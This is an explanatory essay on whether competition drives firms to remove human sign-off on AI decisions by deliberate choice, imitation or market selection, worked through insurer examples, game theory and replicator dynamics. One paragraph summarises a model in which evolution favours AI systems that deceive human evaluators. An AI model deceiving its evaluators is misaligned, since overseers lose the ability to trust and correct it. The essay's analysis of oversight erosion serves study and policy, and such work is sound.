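# Market selection and deliberate choice as drivers of competitive delegation to AI

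## Two explanations for handing decisions to AI under competition

Firms and governments use AI systems to prepare decisions that a person then approves. Under delegation, the AI system's decision takes effect without human approval. Some researchers in economics and AI safety expect competition to push organisations to delegate most decisions, even when their leaders would rather not. They offer two explanations. The first is that leaders may drop human approval because they judge that their rivals leave them no better option. The second is that organisations that keep human approval may shrink and close while the others grow, whatever their leaders think.

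### An industry with and without sign-off

Suppose ten insurers settle claims for storm damage. At each one, an AI system reads the claim, the photographs and the policy, then recommends paying, refusing or sending an inspector. The insurer is the principal, the party on whose behalf the system works. At some of the insurers, an adjuster reads the recommendation before the letter goes out. This counts as human oversight only if the adjuster has the time to open the file, the skill to spot a mistake and the authority to overrule the system. An adjuster who clears a file every ninety seconds does little more than sign it. At the other insurers, the recommendation goes straight to the customer.

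Having adjusters sign off on an AI system's claim decisions adds salary costs and makes customers wait. An insurer that drops this step can lower its premiums and pay claims within the hour, but it loses its chance to catch the system's errors, some of which will surface only years later, in court. Insurers face competitive pressure because customers and investors can move between them, so what one insurer does changes what the others earn.

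To keep the arithmetic small, shrink the industry to two insurers and score each one's result for the year. The scores are invented.

| | B keeps sign-off | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps sign-off** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A delegates** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If only one firm delegates, it takes customers from its rival and scores 4, while the rival still has to pay its adjusters from a smaller income and scores 1. If both delegate, neither has an edge and both suffer from uncaught errors, so each scores 2. Each scored 3 with sign-off, which is why people call the situation a trap.

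One can read these scores as profits, which a board looks at and reasons about, or as the rates at which the insurers grow, whether or not any board has seen the table. The two explanations disagree mostly about which reading is right.

### Replacement and incentive in *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI systems that fill those roles better would remove that need, and with it much of the pressure to treat people well. For instance, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to ensure that its citizens are represented. Competition drives this change without anyone having to plan it, and the paper describes competition in two ways.

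The paper also describes replacement, which can happen without any firm changing its mind. It predicts that decision-makers at all levels will come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and that "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." Companies that maintain strict oversight would be at a serious disadvantage and might become uncompetitive. Investors would shift capital towards businesses that can scale without people.

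Other sentences describe leaders yielding to incentives. Firms "will face intense competitive pressure to adopt and delegate authority to these systems." They stop training people for tasks they expect AI to take over, which requires foresight. They may break a law that requires oversight because delegating is profitable. The conclusion attributes the whole process to individuals and institutions "following their local incentives".

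The word "displaced" is ambiguous here, because the people who resist are decision-makers, not organisations. Suppose an insurer's board dismisses a cautious chief executive and the successor lays off the adjusters. The executive has been replaced, but the firm has survived by changing its practice. Kulveit and colleagues do not specify whether they mean the displacement of executives or of firms. They are also less definite about states than about firms. In discussing geopolitical competition, they write that countries that rely on humans are at a "significant disadvantage", but not that those countries disappear. They come closest to a pure selection argument about states in summarising a 2015 article by Dafoe, who argues that economic and military competition constrains the large-scale outcome even though everyone is free, locally and for a while, to make uncompetitive choices.

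*Adopt or Be Undercut*, a working paper by the independent author Ziekenoppasser-Powell (2026), also conflates the two explanations. In its account, directors' duty to deliver efficiency turns AI adoption into a baseline that "competitive selection progressively enforces". But the duty influences directors as they make decisions, whereas selection affects firms that lose business.

### Entering the trap knowingly

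The competing explanation is deliberate choice. In this account, principals see where the race leads and still delegate, because each expects to do better that way, given what its rivals do.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a formal version, though about jobs rather than sign-off. In its model, each firm decides what share of its workers to replace with AI. Displaced workers spend less, which hurts every firm in the industry. A firm that automates keeps the whole cost saving but bears only its own share of the lost sales, a tenth if there are ten firms. So each firm automates more than the firms would jointly want, whatever the others do. They can all see that layoffs reduce demand, but "knowing this is not enough for firms to stop it". For the insurers, the damage would come more from uncaught errors than from customers' lost wages, but each insurer would still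 keep its own saving and share the cost.

In the basic version of this model, the firms are identical and all choose once, at the same moment. No firm can outgrow another or close, so the model fully explains a race without relying on market selection.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite a leader who sounds like the ones in their model. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would "reach the same conclusion" within a year. But such statements are weak evidence of deliberate choice, because a manager who had simply copied a competitor would probably say much the same thing.

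### Alchian on foresight, luck and copying

The economist Armen Alchian distinguished market selection from deliberate choice long before anyone applied the distinction to AI. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) noted that firms cannot foresee the results of their actions. Each action has a range of possible outcomes, so a manager cannot follow the instruction to "maximise profit". He argued that economists could still predict which kinds of firm would prevail, because survival depends on the profits a firm actually makes and not on the reasoning behind them.

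Alchian's example is a crowd of travellers who leave Chicago by roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so eventually only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them wise. If the petrol were moved to another road, the pattern of travel would change even though no traveller had changed course. Alchian wrote that survivors may look as if they had adapted to their environment when in truth "the environment has adopted them". The same pattern would appear with or without foresight.

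Under the selection explanation, delegation to AI becomes more common because organisations that delegate grow more or survive more often, even if no organisation changes its practice.

Alchian thought that real managers, unlike random travellers, mostly copied what successful firms had in common. He listed several reasons: managers have no clear criterion for a good decision, conditions keep changing, too many factors need attention and all of them are uncertain, trial and error does not lead reliably to the best position, and managers know that what counts is their standing relative to competitors. Copying also spares a manager from making his own decision, which would be "inexcusable" if it went wrong.

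Imitation means that an organisation copies a practice from one that appears to be doing better, without working out its own best reply. As with choice, somebody in a surviving organisation changes the practice on purpose, but past results drive the change, as they do in selection, and nobody needs to understand them. Those results may be due to luck. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until both players have won the same number of tosses. At a toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. An insurer that dropped its adjusters and has had ten good years may also have been lucky, and its imitators would have no way to tell.

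Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, so it is part of his evolutionary mechanism rather than an alternative to it. Economists still disagree about what kind of argument he made. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists claim his article as a revival of their tradition, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximisation, similar to Milton Friedman's argument that firms behave "as if" they maximised profits. The study also traces Alchian's interest in uncertainty to military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation.

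### Why the outcome does not reveal the cause

Suppose each of the ten insurers handles 100,000 claims a year. Two of them delegate claims decisions to AI systems, so AI systems decide on their own 20% of the industry's claims. Some years later, that share is 90%.

In one history, no insurer changed its practice, but the two delegators grew to 450,000 claims each while the other eight shrank to 12,500 each. In another, every insurer stayed the same size, but seven of the eight holdouts dropped sign-off. A regulator needs the records of individual firms to tell these histories apart, because the industry total is the same in both.

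Interviews would be of limited help in distinguishing the two explanations. Alchian imagined a rise in wages after which every businessman reports, perhaps truthfully, that he has not adjusted his workforce. The average ratio of labour to capital still falls, because firms that happened to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs and survive more often. Similarly, ten insurers could each report an unchanged policy on sign-off while the practice disappeared from the industry.

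Choice and imitation are harder to tell apart, because both leave records of surviving firms that switched. To distinguish them, a researcher would need to know what the managers knew and whether they would still have switched if the firm they were watching had done badly.

An insurer may drop its adjusters because its board fears that the firm will otherwise go under. The board is then choosing to delegate because it expects the market to replace firms that don't. If every board reasons this way, human sign-off can disappear from the industry without a single bankruptcy, so a prediction that cautious firms will fail is not evidence that any have.

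### What depends on the answer

*Speed.* A board can end human sign-off on AI decisions at one meeting, and ten boards can do it in a quarter. Selection works only as customers move and firms shrink, so its pace depends on how large an advantage delegating firms have and how many of them there were at the start. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds that in populations of AI agents, adaptation through selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted type starts out rare. That dependence on starting numbers disappears once individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Firms are not AI agents, but copying and deliberate choice presumably work faster than replacement among firms too.

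*Reversibility.* An insurer that chose to delegate can hire adjusters again if it regrets the choice, unlike one that has closed, but it can lose that ability while still in business. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) describes how organisations cut human review in small steps, each reasonable, then reduce staffing, let their procedures for exceptions lapse and build other tools around the machine's output. Each period of use makes going back harder, even where the original decision was provisional.

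*Policy.* If leaders already see the trap, warning them about it adds nothing. They need different payoffs or an agreement that also binds their rivals. Under selection, if a campaign persuaded half the insurers to keep their adjusters, the main effect would be to make that half shrink, so a government would have to change which firms grow. Under imitation, making the failures of delegating firms as visible as their successes might matter a good deal. A charge on every unreviewed decision would lower both the profits and the growth of firms that delegate, so the case for it depends less on which explanation is right than the case for an appeal to conscience does.

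### Cowen's request for a model

The arguments so far are verbal, and verbal arguments about evolution are easy to make. The economist Tyler Cowen made this complaint in April 2023 about Dan Hendrycks's paper arguing that natural selection favours AIs over humans. In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics both have many formal models, and asked why nobody had built one for this case. He wanted the model to assume that people will, at least early on, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, and that people can give AIs incentives by contract, as an employer does with a worker whose effort is hard to observe.

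Little came of the challenge at first. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a basic economics style model of ai existential risk*, quotes Cowen's later version ("Show us your models") and reports that the AI-risk community had basically ignored it. The post also describes its writer's initial doubt, a common one, that such a model has enough free parameters to yield any result one likes. The doubt is fair, but writing down a model requires stating what competes, what it passes on and who can change course, and prose versions of the argument tend to leave these open.

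Later models support Cowen's hunch that human preferences matter, but they don't fully support his optimism. In Harris's (2026) *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, humans decide how much computing power each AI's descendants receive. If deceiving the human evaluators adds to the reproductive success an AI gets from its real ability, evolution selects for both ability and deception. In Lo and Zhao's (2026) *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, people decide which AI systems to restore after a breakdown that hits many related systems at once. Selection can then favour systems that help people, even if helping somewhat reduces their own replication. This advantage disappears if people judge poorly which systems helped them, or if the systems become able to restore themselves.

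In both models the competitors are AI systems. In a model of the insurers, the competitors would have to be firms, with sign-off as the trait that varies among them, and the modeller would have to state whether a board can change it. The model is a game if boards can change sign-off and firm sizes are fixed, and an evolutionary model if boards cannot change it and firms can grow or shrink.

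## Game models in which principals choose to delegate

In the two-insurer example, insurer A does better by delegating whatever B does. If B keeps sign-off, A scores 3 by keeping it too and 4 by delegating. If B delegates, A scores 1 by keeping sign-off and 2 by delegating. B's board faces the same scores, so both delegate and both end at 2. Mutual delegation is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

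If the insurers play only once, a board delegates whether it can predict its rival's choice perfectly or not at all.

### Restraint under threat of retaliation

Foresight matters when the game repeats, because A's choice this year can affect B's choice next year. Suppose the insurers play every year with no known end, and each keeps sign-off until the other drops it, then delegates permanently. B's threat to delegate is believable because B is better off delegating once A has.

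Let the discount factor δ be the value a board puts on a point next year relative to a point now. Keeping sign-off brings 3 points every year, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Dropping it unilaterally brings 4 points in the first year and 2 in each later year, worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping sign-off is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more.

Most boards are more patient than that. With a yearly δ of 0.9, A would lose by cheating even if B took six years to notice. But the threshold depends on the scores. If a lone delegator scored 12 instead of 4, δ would have to be at least 0.9 to deter A. If the customers A won in its first year never went back, so that A still scored 3 after B retaliated, no δ below 1 would deter A.

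Restraint also fails if both firms know when the game will end. Neither can be punished after the last year, so both delegate in that year. Because they will delegate then regardless, the threat of punishment cannot deter delegation the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Boards would be in this position if they all expected human adjusters to be obsolete by a particular year. Even with no end date, delegating every year remains an equilibrium, so repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

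### Gaining from an agent with different goals

In the game so far, delegation benefits principals because it saves salaries and time. In the 1980s, economists studying owners who hire managers found a different motive. An owner can gain by handing decisions to someone whose goals differ from the owner's, provided that rivals know about it. *Managerial delegation theory revisited*, by Fanti, Gori and Sodini, traces this idea to Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987).

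Suppose the two insurers sell identical storm policies. The price in pounds is 80 minus the total number of policies sold, in thousands, and each policy costs £20 to serve. Each insurer decides how many to sell. If B sells q thousand, A's profit is highest when A sells 30 − q/2 thousand. When both follow this rule, each sells 20,000 policies at £40 and makes a profit of £400,000.

A would like B to sell less. If B were sure that A would sell 30,000, B's best reply would be 15,000, the price would be £35 and A would earn £450,000. But A can't achieve this just by announcing that it will sell 30,000, because B can work out that A would earn more by selling 22,500 once B had cut back to 15,000.

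A's owner can get round this by hiring a manager whose bonus depends on revenue minus a quarter of costs. The manager then acts as if a policy cost £5 to serve, so 30,000 is his best reply to B's 15,000. The owner, who cares only about profit, earns £50,000 more by employing a manager who doesn't maximise profit.

B's owner can do the same. When both owners choose their bonus schemes this way, each manager counts 40% of costs under the formulas in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987). Each insurer sells 24,000 policies at £32.

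| Profit in £ thousands | B's manager maximises profit | B's owner picks the bonus scheme |
|---|---|---|
| **A's manager maximises profit** | A 400, B 400 | A 225, B 450 |
| **A's owner picks the bonus scheme** | A 450, B 225 | A 288, B 288 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, although customers benefit from the lower price.

The result reverses when firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price. Each owner then wants the rival to charge more, and can encourage this by hiring a manager who is reluctant to chase sales. Fershtman and Judd show that both firms end up with higher prices and higher profits than if their managers had maximised profit. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, likewise finds that delegation moves price competition towards collusion and quantity competition towards perfect competition. Under quantity competition, both firms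 therefore earn less by delegating, even though each has an incentive to do it.

The strategic reason to delegate also depends on there being few rivals. In Fershtman and Judd's model of quantity competition, managers' incentives approach plain profit maximisation as the number of firms grows. A monopolist has no strategic reason to distort its manager's incentives either.

Fanti and colleagues add the exception that owners may prefer not to delegate in this way if managers bargain over their bonus schemes. This may matter less for AI, since an AI system presumably does not bargain over its objective, though the company selling it might.

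### When an AI agent counts as a commitment

A gains from the bonus scheme only if B knows about it. If A introduced the scheme secretly, B would go on selling 20,000 policies. A's manager would sell 27,500, and A would earn about £344,000, less than with an ordinary manager. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts. They defend this by pointing out that contracts rarely change, rivals learn from repeated dealings, and each owner wants its contract known.

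An AI agent could take the manager's place if B could find out how it behaves and believed that A wouldn't change or overrule it after B had reacted. The agent's behaviour may be easy to observe. If it sells policies online, B can request thousands of quotes and infer its rule. It is harder for A to convince B that it will leave the agent alone, because a firm can rewrite an AI system's instructions in an afternoon. Fershtman and Judd's point about rarely changed contracts therefore fits AI agents poorly, unless an outside auditor or a contract with heavy penalties keeps the firm from changing or overruling the agent.

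Human oversight undermines such a commitment. An executive who could overrule A's agent would cut sales to 22,500 as soon as B retreated, so B would have no reason to retreat. Removing the executive's veto could then raise A's profit even if the executive worked for free and the AI system made no better decisions. This is an inference from a theory about human managers, and it applies only where a few rivals watch each other closely. But it implies that cheaper or better human review would not always be enough to keep humans in charge.

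### Foreseeing the damage and automating anyway

In the layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, more rivals make the problem worse. Each of N identical firms can pay a person a wage w to do a task or have an AI system do it for c, which saves s = w − c. Each further task is harder to automate, and k measures how steeply that difficulty rises.

Each displaced worker reduces spending on the industry's products by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. Here η is the share of lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. The firms split the industry's revenue equally, so a firm that automates one more task loses only ℓ/N. The share of tasks it automates is

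- (s − ℓ/N)/k if each firm decides for itself;
- (s − ℓ)/k if the firms maximise their joint profit.

Rivals' layoffs also reduce a firm's revenue, but by an amount it cannot influence, so they drop out of its decision.

In an example by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and they recover 30% of lost pay. With ten firms and both w and k set to 1, s is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35. Each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although all of them would do best at 35%. Automation raises each firm's profit by about 1.2% of its original wage bill, compared with 6.1% if they all automated 35%. A monopolist would automate only 35%, because it would bear the whole loss in demand.

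Better AI doesn't solve this. If an AI system also produces more per task than a person, each firm automates further to take market share from the others, but the gains in market share cancel out when every firm does it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies by asking whether each changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. A universal basic income doesn't, because it adds the same amount to demand whatever the firm does. A tax on profits doesn't either, because it shrinks the payoff from every choice in proportion. Retraining helps by raising η, but it closes the gap only if displaced workers recover all their lost pay. Giving workers a share of profits also helps, but no firm would volunteer, because with these numbers it would get back five pence in sales for each pound it gave up. If nine of the ten firms formed a pact, they would cut their automation to 38.5%, but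 each member would gain by leaving. A tax on each automated task closes the gap. The right rate here is 31.5% of a wage, which is the part of the damage that falls on rivals.

The weakest part of the model is the claim that the lost demand is not replaced. Displaced workers' income goes to owners, who save more of it. In a frictionless economy, interest rates would then fall until someone else borrowed and spent the money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this but argue that the loss is real when interest rates are already near zero or displaced workers can't borrow.

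The insurer case doesn't depend on that dispute, because the damage comes from uncaught errors. The result applies to insurers only to the extent that they share this damage, for instance if a few scandals make customers lose trust in insurers generally. If a court makes an insurer pay for its own errors, that insurer already has a reason to take them into account.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also doubt that threats of retaliation could restrain automation. They argue that rivals can't observe how much a firm has automated, that sunk costs make automation hard to undo, and that cheating is harder to detect among many firms. They make this argument only verbally, since their model has a single round. The claim that rivals can't observe automation seems too strong for layoffs, since Block's were public. It is more convincing for sign-off, because outsiders can't easily tell an adjuster who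 reads each file from one who clears it in ninety seconds.

### Delegating without checking

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to individual users of AI. Users can check outputs when the stakes require it, or accept them by default. A user does best by accepting everything while others check, second best when everyone checks, third best when everyone accepts, and worst when checking alone. The insurers' scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 follow the same order. Checking takes effort from the user now, while everyone shares the benefit of reliable information.

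Hila describes how this could turn into "delegation lock-in". A user's benefit has two parts: the quality of the output relative to the effort spent, and a bonus that grows with the number of people working the same way. Beyond some level of adoption, quality falls because errors circulate and people lose the skill to spot them. Users keep delegating because it takes little effort and stopping would put them at a disadvantage.

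In Hila's account, a stubborn minority may instead keep checking because they value understanding or accuracy for its own sake, or institutions may impose audits and rules about disclosing sources. Hila expects that open discussion of how people should use AI will create obligations, whereas merely seeing others delegate encourages more delegation.

Hila assumes the order of the payoffs and does not measure it, so the dilemma is a premise of the argument. The account also contains a tension, because lock-in relies on a critical mass of users, but in a prisoner's dilemma even the first person to try delegation is better off. A critical mass would matter in a different game, such as one where a lone delegating insurer scored 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because journalists and regulators singled it out. Then neither insurer would want to be the first to delegate or the last to keep its adjusters,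 so there would be two Nash equilibria, one where both delegate and one where both keep their adjusters.

### What choice models predict

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model without integration costs, firms automate everything or nothing, so adoption can change suddenly. With the numbers above and ten firms, no firm automates when AI costs 97% of a wage, but every firm automates fully when it costs 96%. Rising integration costs would make the change gradual.

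A change in beliefs about rivals can also cause a jump, but only in a game with more than one equilibrium. In the version where a lone delegator scores 2.5, a board keeps sign-off if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. News that lowers this estimate from 70% to 60% changes the decision, and two boards that read the same news may switch in the same quarter. Delegation can also spread quickly through copying, so a sudden change would be stronger evidence against pure selection than for deliberate choice.

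In the original game, a charge of 1.5 points a year on delegation makes sign-off the better choice, but the insurers delegate again when the government scraps the charge. If the game has two equilibria, a temporary charge can have a permanent effect, because it moves both insurers back to sign-off and neither then wants to be the first to resume delegation.

Sunk costs can prevent a reversal. Suppose rehiring and training adjusters costs 6 points. Under the charge, sign-off is better by half a point a year, which is worth 5 points in total at a discount factor of 0.9. An insurer that still has its adjusters keeps them, but one that has dismissed them doesn't hire them back, because rehiring would cost more than it gains.

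A law can affect delegation before it comes into force. Suppose the government announces that sign-off will be compulsory in two years. An insurer that delegates in the meantime gains 1.9 points after discounting, but then has to pay 6 points, worth about 4.9 today, to rehire its adjusters. It therefore keeps them, even if its board sees only about a 40% chance that the law will come into force. If rehiring were free, insurers would delegate until the last day. Under pure selection, an announcement changes nothing until it affects which firms grow.

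Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which the prospect of automation reduces competition even though no firm automates. When entry costs are in a middle range, a potential entrant stays out because one more firm would lead the industry to automate fully, leaving profits too low to cover the cost of entering.

### How much managers need to know

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that every firm sees how its layoffs reduce spending, but they don't show that real managers see this. They report that US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for roughly 55,000 of them, which at most suggests that some managers expect savings.

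However, the main result barely depends on the assumption. A firm that ignored lost demand would automate 70% of its tasks instead of 66.5%, and the difference shrinks as the number of firms grows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, but note that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale. This pattern would be evidence for the externality they describe, but shortsighted firms would produce it too, so it wouldn't show that managers had foreseen the harm.

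A board does need to know its own payoff, which is difficult when deciding whether to keep sign-off because the salary savings appear long before the court claims. Suppose these claims cost each delegating insurer another 1.5 points a year that the table omits. Keeping sign-off would then be the best choice whatever the rival did. Boards that delegated would be making a mistake, and publishing error rates could correct it without any tax or treaty.

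A board can also err in the other direction by assuming that its adjusters still read every file, in which case it may be paying for protection it doesn't get. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 working paper by Bastani and Cachon, who find that as AI gets more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to pay people to oversee it effectively.

Boards need to know more to sustain restraint than to delegate. Each board can sustain restraint by threats only if it can tell whether its rival still has real sign-off and has some idea of how patient the rival is and what it would gain by cheating. A board needs only an estimate of its own costs and revenue to drop its adjusters, and it may drop them even if that estimate is wrong.

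## Evolutionary models and where they depart from Nash equilibrium

Suppose no board ever reconsiders whether to keep sign-off or delegate, so only the insurers' sizes change. The scores in the two-insurer game then represent growth rates, so patience, threats and beliefs about rivals no longer matter.

### Replicator dynamics

Suppose thousands of insurers each compete with one random rival at a time. Let x be the share of the industry that keeps sign-off. An insurer with sign-off scores 3 against a rival that also has it and 1 against a delegator, so its average score is 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x. A delegator scores 4 against an insurer with sign-off and 2 against another delegator, so its average is 4x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + 2x. Delegators therefore average 1 point more, whatever x is.

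If each group grows at a rate equal to its score, the ratio of sign-off business to delegated business, x/(1 − x), shrinks at a rate of 1 per unit of time. In terms of the share, this means

dx/dt = −x(1 − x).

This is an example of replicator dynamics, a rule under which a practice's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. For a practice i with share xᵢ and payoff Fᵢ, the rule is dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄), where F̄ is the average payoff. *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2011) traces the rule to Taylor and Jonker (1978).

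Sign-off declines slowly at first, because there are few delegators to grow, and slowly again at the end, because little sign-off is left to displace. It takes 4.6 units of time to fall from 99% to 50% and another 4.6 to reach 1%. The number of years this takes depends on how large a growth advantage one point represents.

The industry's average score is 2 + x, so it falls from 3 to 2 as sign-off disappears. Selection lowers the average because an insurer that delegates gains one point but lowers its rival's score by two. Adding the same amount to every growth rate would leave the equation unchanged, so sign-off can disappear even from an industry where every insurer is growing.

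### How copying produces the same equation

The equation can also describe an industry where no insurer changes size. Suppose each board occasionally looks at one random competitor and, if the competitor scored higher, copies its practice with a probability proportional to the difference. A board with sign-off looks at a delegator with probability 1 − x, and the delegator always scores 1 higher, so the share of boards with sign-off again falls by x(1 − x) per unit of time.

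Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, list two other copying rules that lead to replicator dynamics. A firm's chance of copying another depends only on how well the other firm is doing under the first rule, and only on how badly the copier is doing under the second. They also point out that replicator dynamics began as a model of natural selection and theorists only later reinterpreted it as a model of imitation.

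So a close fit between this curve and the spread of delegation is not evidence for selection over copying. The two processes can still lead to different outcomes, because selection depends on growth, whereas copying depends on whatever results a competitor can see. If delegating insurers reported high profits while losing customers, sign-off would decline under copying and recover under selection.

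### Rest points and Nash equilibria

A rest point is a state in which the shares stop changing. Under replicator dynamics, every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. Not every rest point is a Nash equilibrium, but every stable one is, where stable means that a small disturbance leaves the shares close to where they were. If every practice is present at the start and the shares converge, they also converge to a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call these results the evolutionary folk theorem. In the insurers' game, they mean that selection leads to the same outcome as deliberate choice, with every insurer delegating.

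The game has one other rest point, universal sign-off. It is not a Nash equilibrium, since any insurer would gain by delegating. Under pure selection no insurer tries delegating, although a single delegator would be enough to start a decline in sign-off.

Some Nash equilibria are unstable. In the version of the game where a lone delegator scores 2.5, sign-off and delegation grow equally fast when two-thirds of the industry keeps sign-off. Sign-off spreads if its share is above two-thirds, and delegation spreads if it is below. Boards that choose their practice can switch in response to news, but selection depends only on the actual share. Under selection, a temporary charge on delegation would therefore have to last until insurers with sign-off held more than two-thirds of the market. If the government lifted it sooner, delegation would spread again.

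### When a practice has disappeared

Mertikopoulos and Viossat divide evolutionary dynamics into imitative and innovative ones. Under imitative dynamics, which include pure selection, a practice that is absent at the start never appears. Under innovative dynamics, firms sometimes consider practices that nobody around them uses.

In the replicator equation, sign-off's share approaches zero but never reaches it, whereas a real industry consists of whole firms, so the share can reach zero. If the industry starts evenly split, the equation puts sign-off's share after 10 units of time at about 0.005%, which is less than one firm in 10,000. If a tax then turned the delegators' one-point advantage into a one-point disadvantage, sign-off would return to 50% in the equation after another 10 units. In an industry where the last firm with sign-off had already closed, its share would stay at zero.

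A board that chooses deliberately can work out for itself that sign-off has become profitable, so it doesn't need a surviving example to copy. However, it might no longer be able to find people who can do the work.

### Shares that go round in circles

With only two practices in one population, x can rise or fall but cannot cycle. Cycles become possible when a second population reacts to the first.

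Suppose that reviewing a claim costs an insurer 1, that paying an inflated claim without review costs it 4, and that review always catches the inflation. A claimant who inflates a claim gains 3 if nobody reviews it and loses 1 if somebody does. In the only Nash equilibrium, three-quarters of insurers review claims and a quarter of claimants inflate them. Under replicator dynamics, with selection among insurers and copying among claimants, the two shares circle this equilibrium in a closed loop without reaching it. When most insurers delegate without review, fraud spreads, which makes review profitable. Review then spreads until fraud stops paying. Once fraud is rare, review costs more than it saves, so it declines again.

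Under these assumptions, a revival of human oversight might be one phase of a cycle, which a regulator could mistake for a lasting recovery. Hofbauer and Sandholm cite proofs that no reasonable evolutionary dynamic converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

### The survival of inferior practices

In the original game, delegation strictly dominates sign-off, meaning it scores higher whatever rivals do. A board that knew the scores would never keep a dominated practice. Replicator dynamics eliminate such practices too, because the worse practice's share keeps falling relative to the better one's as long as both exist.

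Hofbauer and Sandholm show that this result is fragile. They prove that in some games a dominated practice survives under any dynamic that meets four conditions:

- small changes in payoffs or shares have only small effects on how the shares move;
- practices with higher payoffs tend to grow faster;
- the shares come to rest only at Nash equilibria;
- an unused practice begins to spread if it would be the best reply.

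One of their examples is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts 2 points and a win adds only 1, which makes the shares of players using each strategy cycle. They add a "feeble twin" of scissors, which earns what scissors earns minus a fixed penalty. Players doing badly with rock or paper switch to anything that currently does better, which for part of each cycle includes the twin. The cycle repeats before the penalty can eliminate the twin.

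The largest penalty at which the twin survives depends on how players revise their choices. Under one rule, a player compares its own payoff with that of an alternative picked from the full list of practices. The twin's share then repeatedly reaches at least 10% at penalties up to 0.31, and at least 1% at penalties up to 0.66. If players instead compare the alternative's payoff with the population average, these limits fall to 0.14 and 0.22. In a similar game, the twin survives even when the dynamic is nine-tenths replicator and one-tenth direct comparison.

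This gives little reason to expect sign-off to survive in the insurers' game. Hofbauer and Sandholm's dominated practices survive only while the shares keep changing, and in the insurers' game the shares move directly to universal delegation.

Dominated practices have a better chance of surviving when copying is biased. The usual models assume that a firm looks at one random competitor, so it encounters each practice in proportion to the number of firms using it. Mertikopoulos and Viossat let firms look at several competitors and choose among them in ways that favour rare or common practices. Dominated practices can then survive, in some cases even when there are only two practices. Mertikopoulos and Viossat also mention research on the evolution of cooperation, in which a conformity bias can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

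Suppose a pull towards the majority adds 2(2x − 1) to the growth rate of sign-off relative to delegation. This offsets the delegators' one-point advantage when 75% of insurers use sign-off. Above that share, sign-off spreads even though every insurer would earn more without it. If the share drops below half, conformity speeds up the decline.

### Selection on relative profit

In an industry with thousands of insurers, an insurer barely changes its own rank by harming a rival, but when there are only two, that harm can decide which one survives. The next example uses a different set of invented scores.

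| | B keeps sign-off | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps sign-off** | A 5, B 5 | A 2, B 4 |
| **A delegates** | A 4, B 2 | A 1, B 1 |

If A delegates alone, its profit falls from 5 to 4, perhaps because of lawsuits over errors, while B's falls from 5 to 2 because A undercuts its prices. A board that maximises its own firm's profit keeps sign-off whatever its rival does, since the firm earns 5 rather than 4 if the rival keeps sign-off and 2 rather than 1 if the rival delegates. But a firm that delegates alone still earns two points more than its rival. If the more profitable insurer takes over the other's customers and capital, delegation replaces sign-off, even though sign-off was the best choice for each firm. Once both delegate, each earns 1 instead of 5.

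Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls such behaviour "spiteful". A firm lowers its own profit and its chance of survival, but harms its profit-maximising competitors more. Schaffer uses this to dispute Milton Friedman's conjecture that profit maximisation sums up what a firm needs to survive. The conjecture can fail when firms have market power, because a firm without it cannot do much damage to another.

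The effect of selection depends on the number of firms. If n insurers meet in random pairs, delegators score 3/(n − 1) − 1 points more than insurers with sign-off, whatever the current mix. The first term arises because a delegator cannot be paired with itself, so it meets slightly fewer delegators than an insurer with sign-off does. The delegators' advantage is 2 points with two insurers and zero with four, and with ten they are two-thirds of a point behind. With these scores, selection would protect sign-off in a large industry.

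The number that matters is how many firms compete for the same means of survival, which may differ from how many sell the same product. If investors compare A with every listed company, damaging B hardly improves A's position. If an insurer closes whenever it earns less than 1.5, mutual delegation forces both to close.

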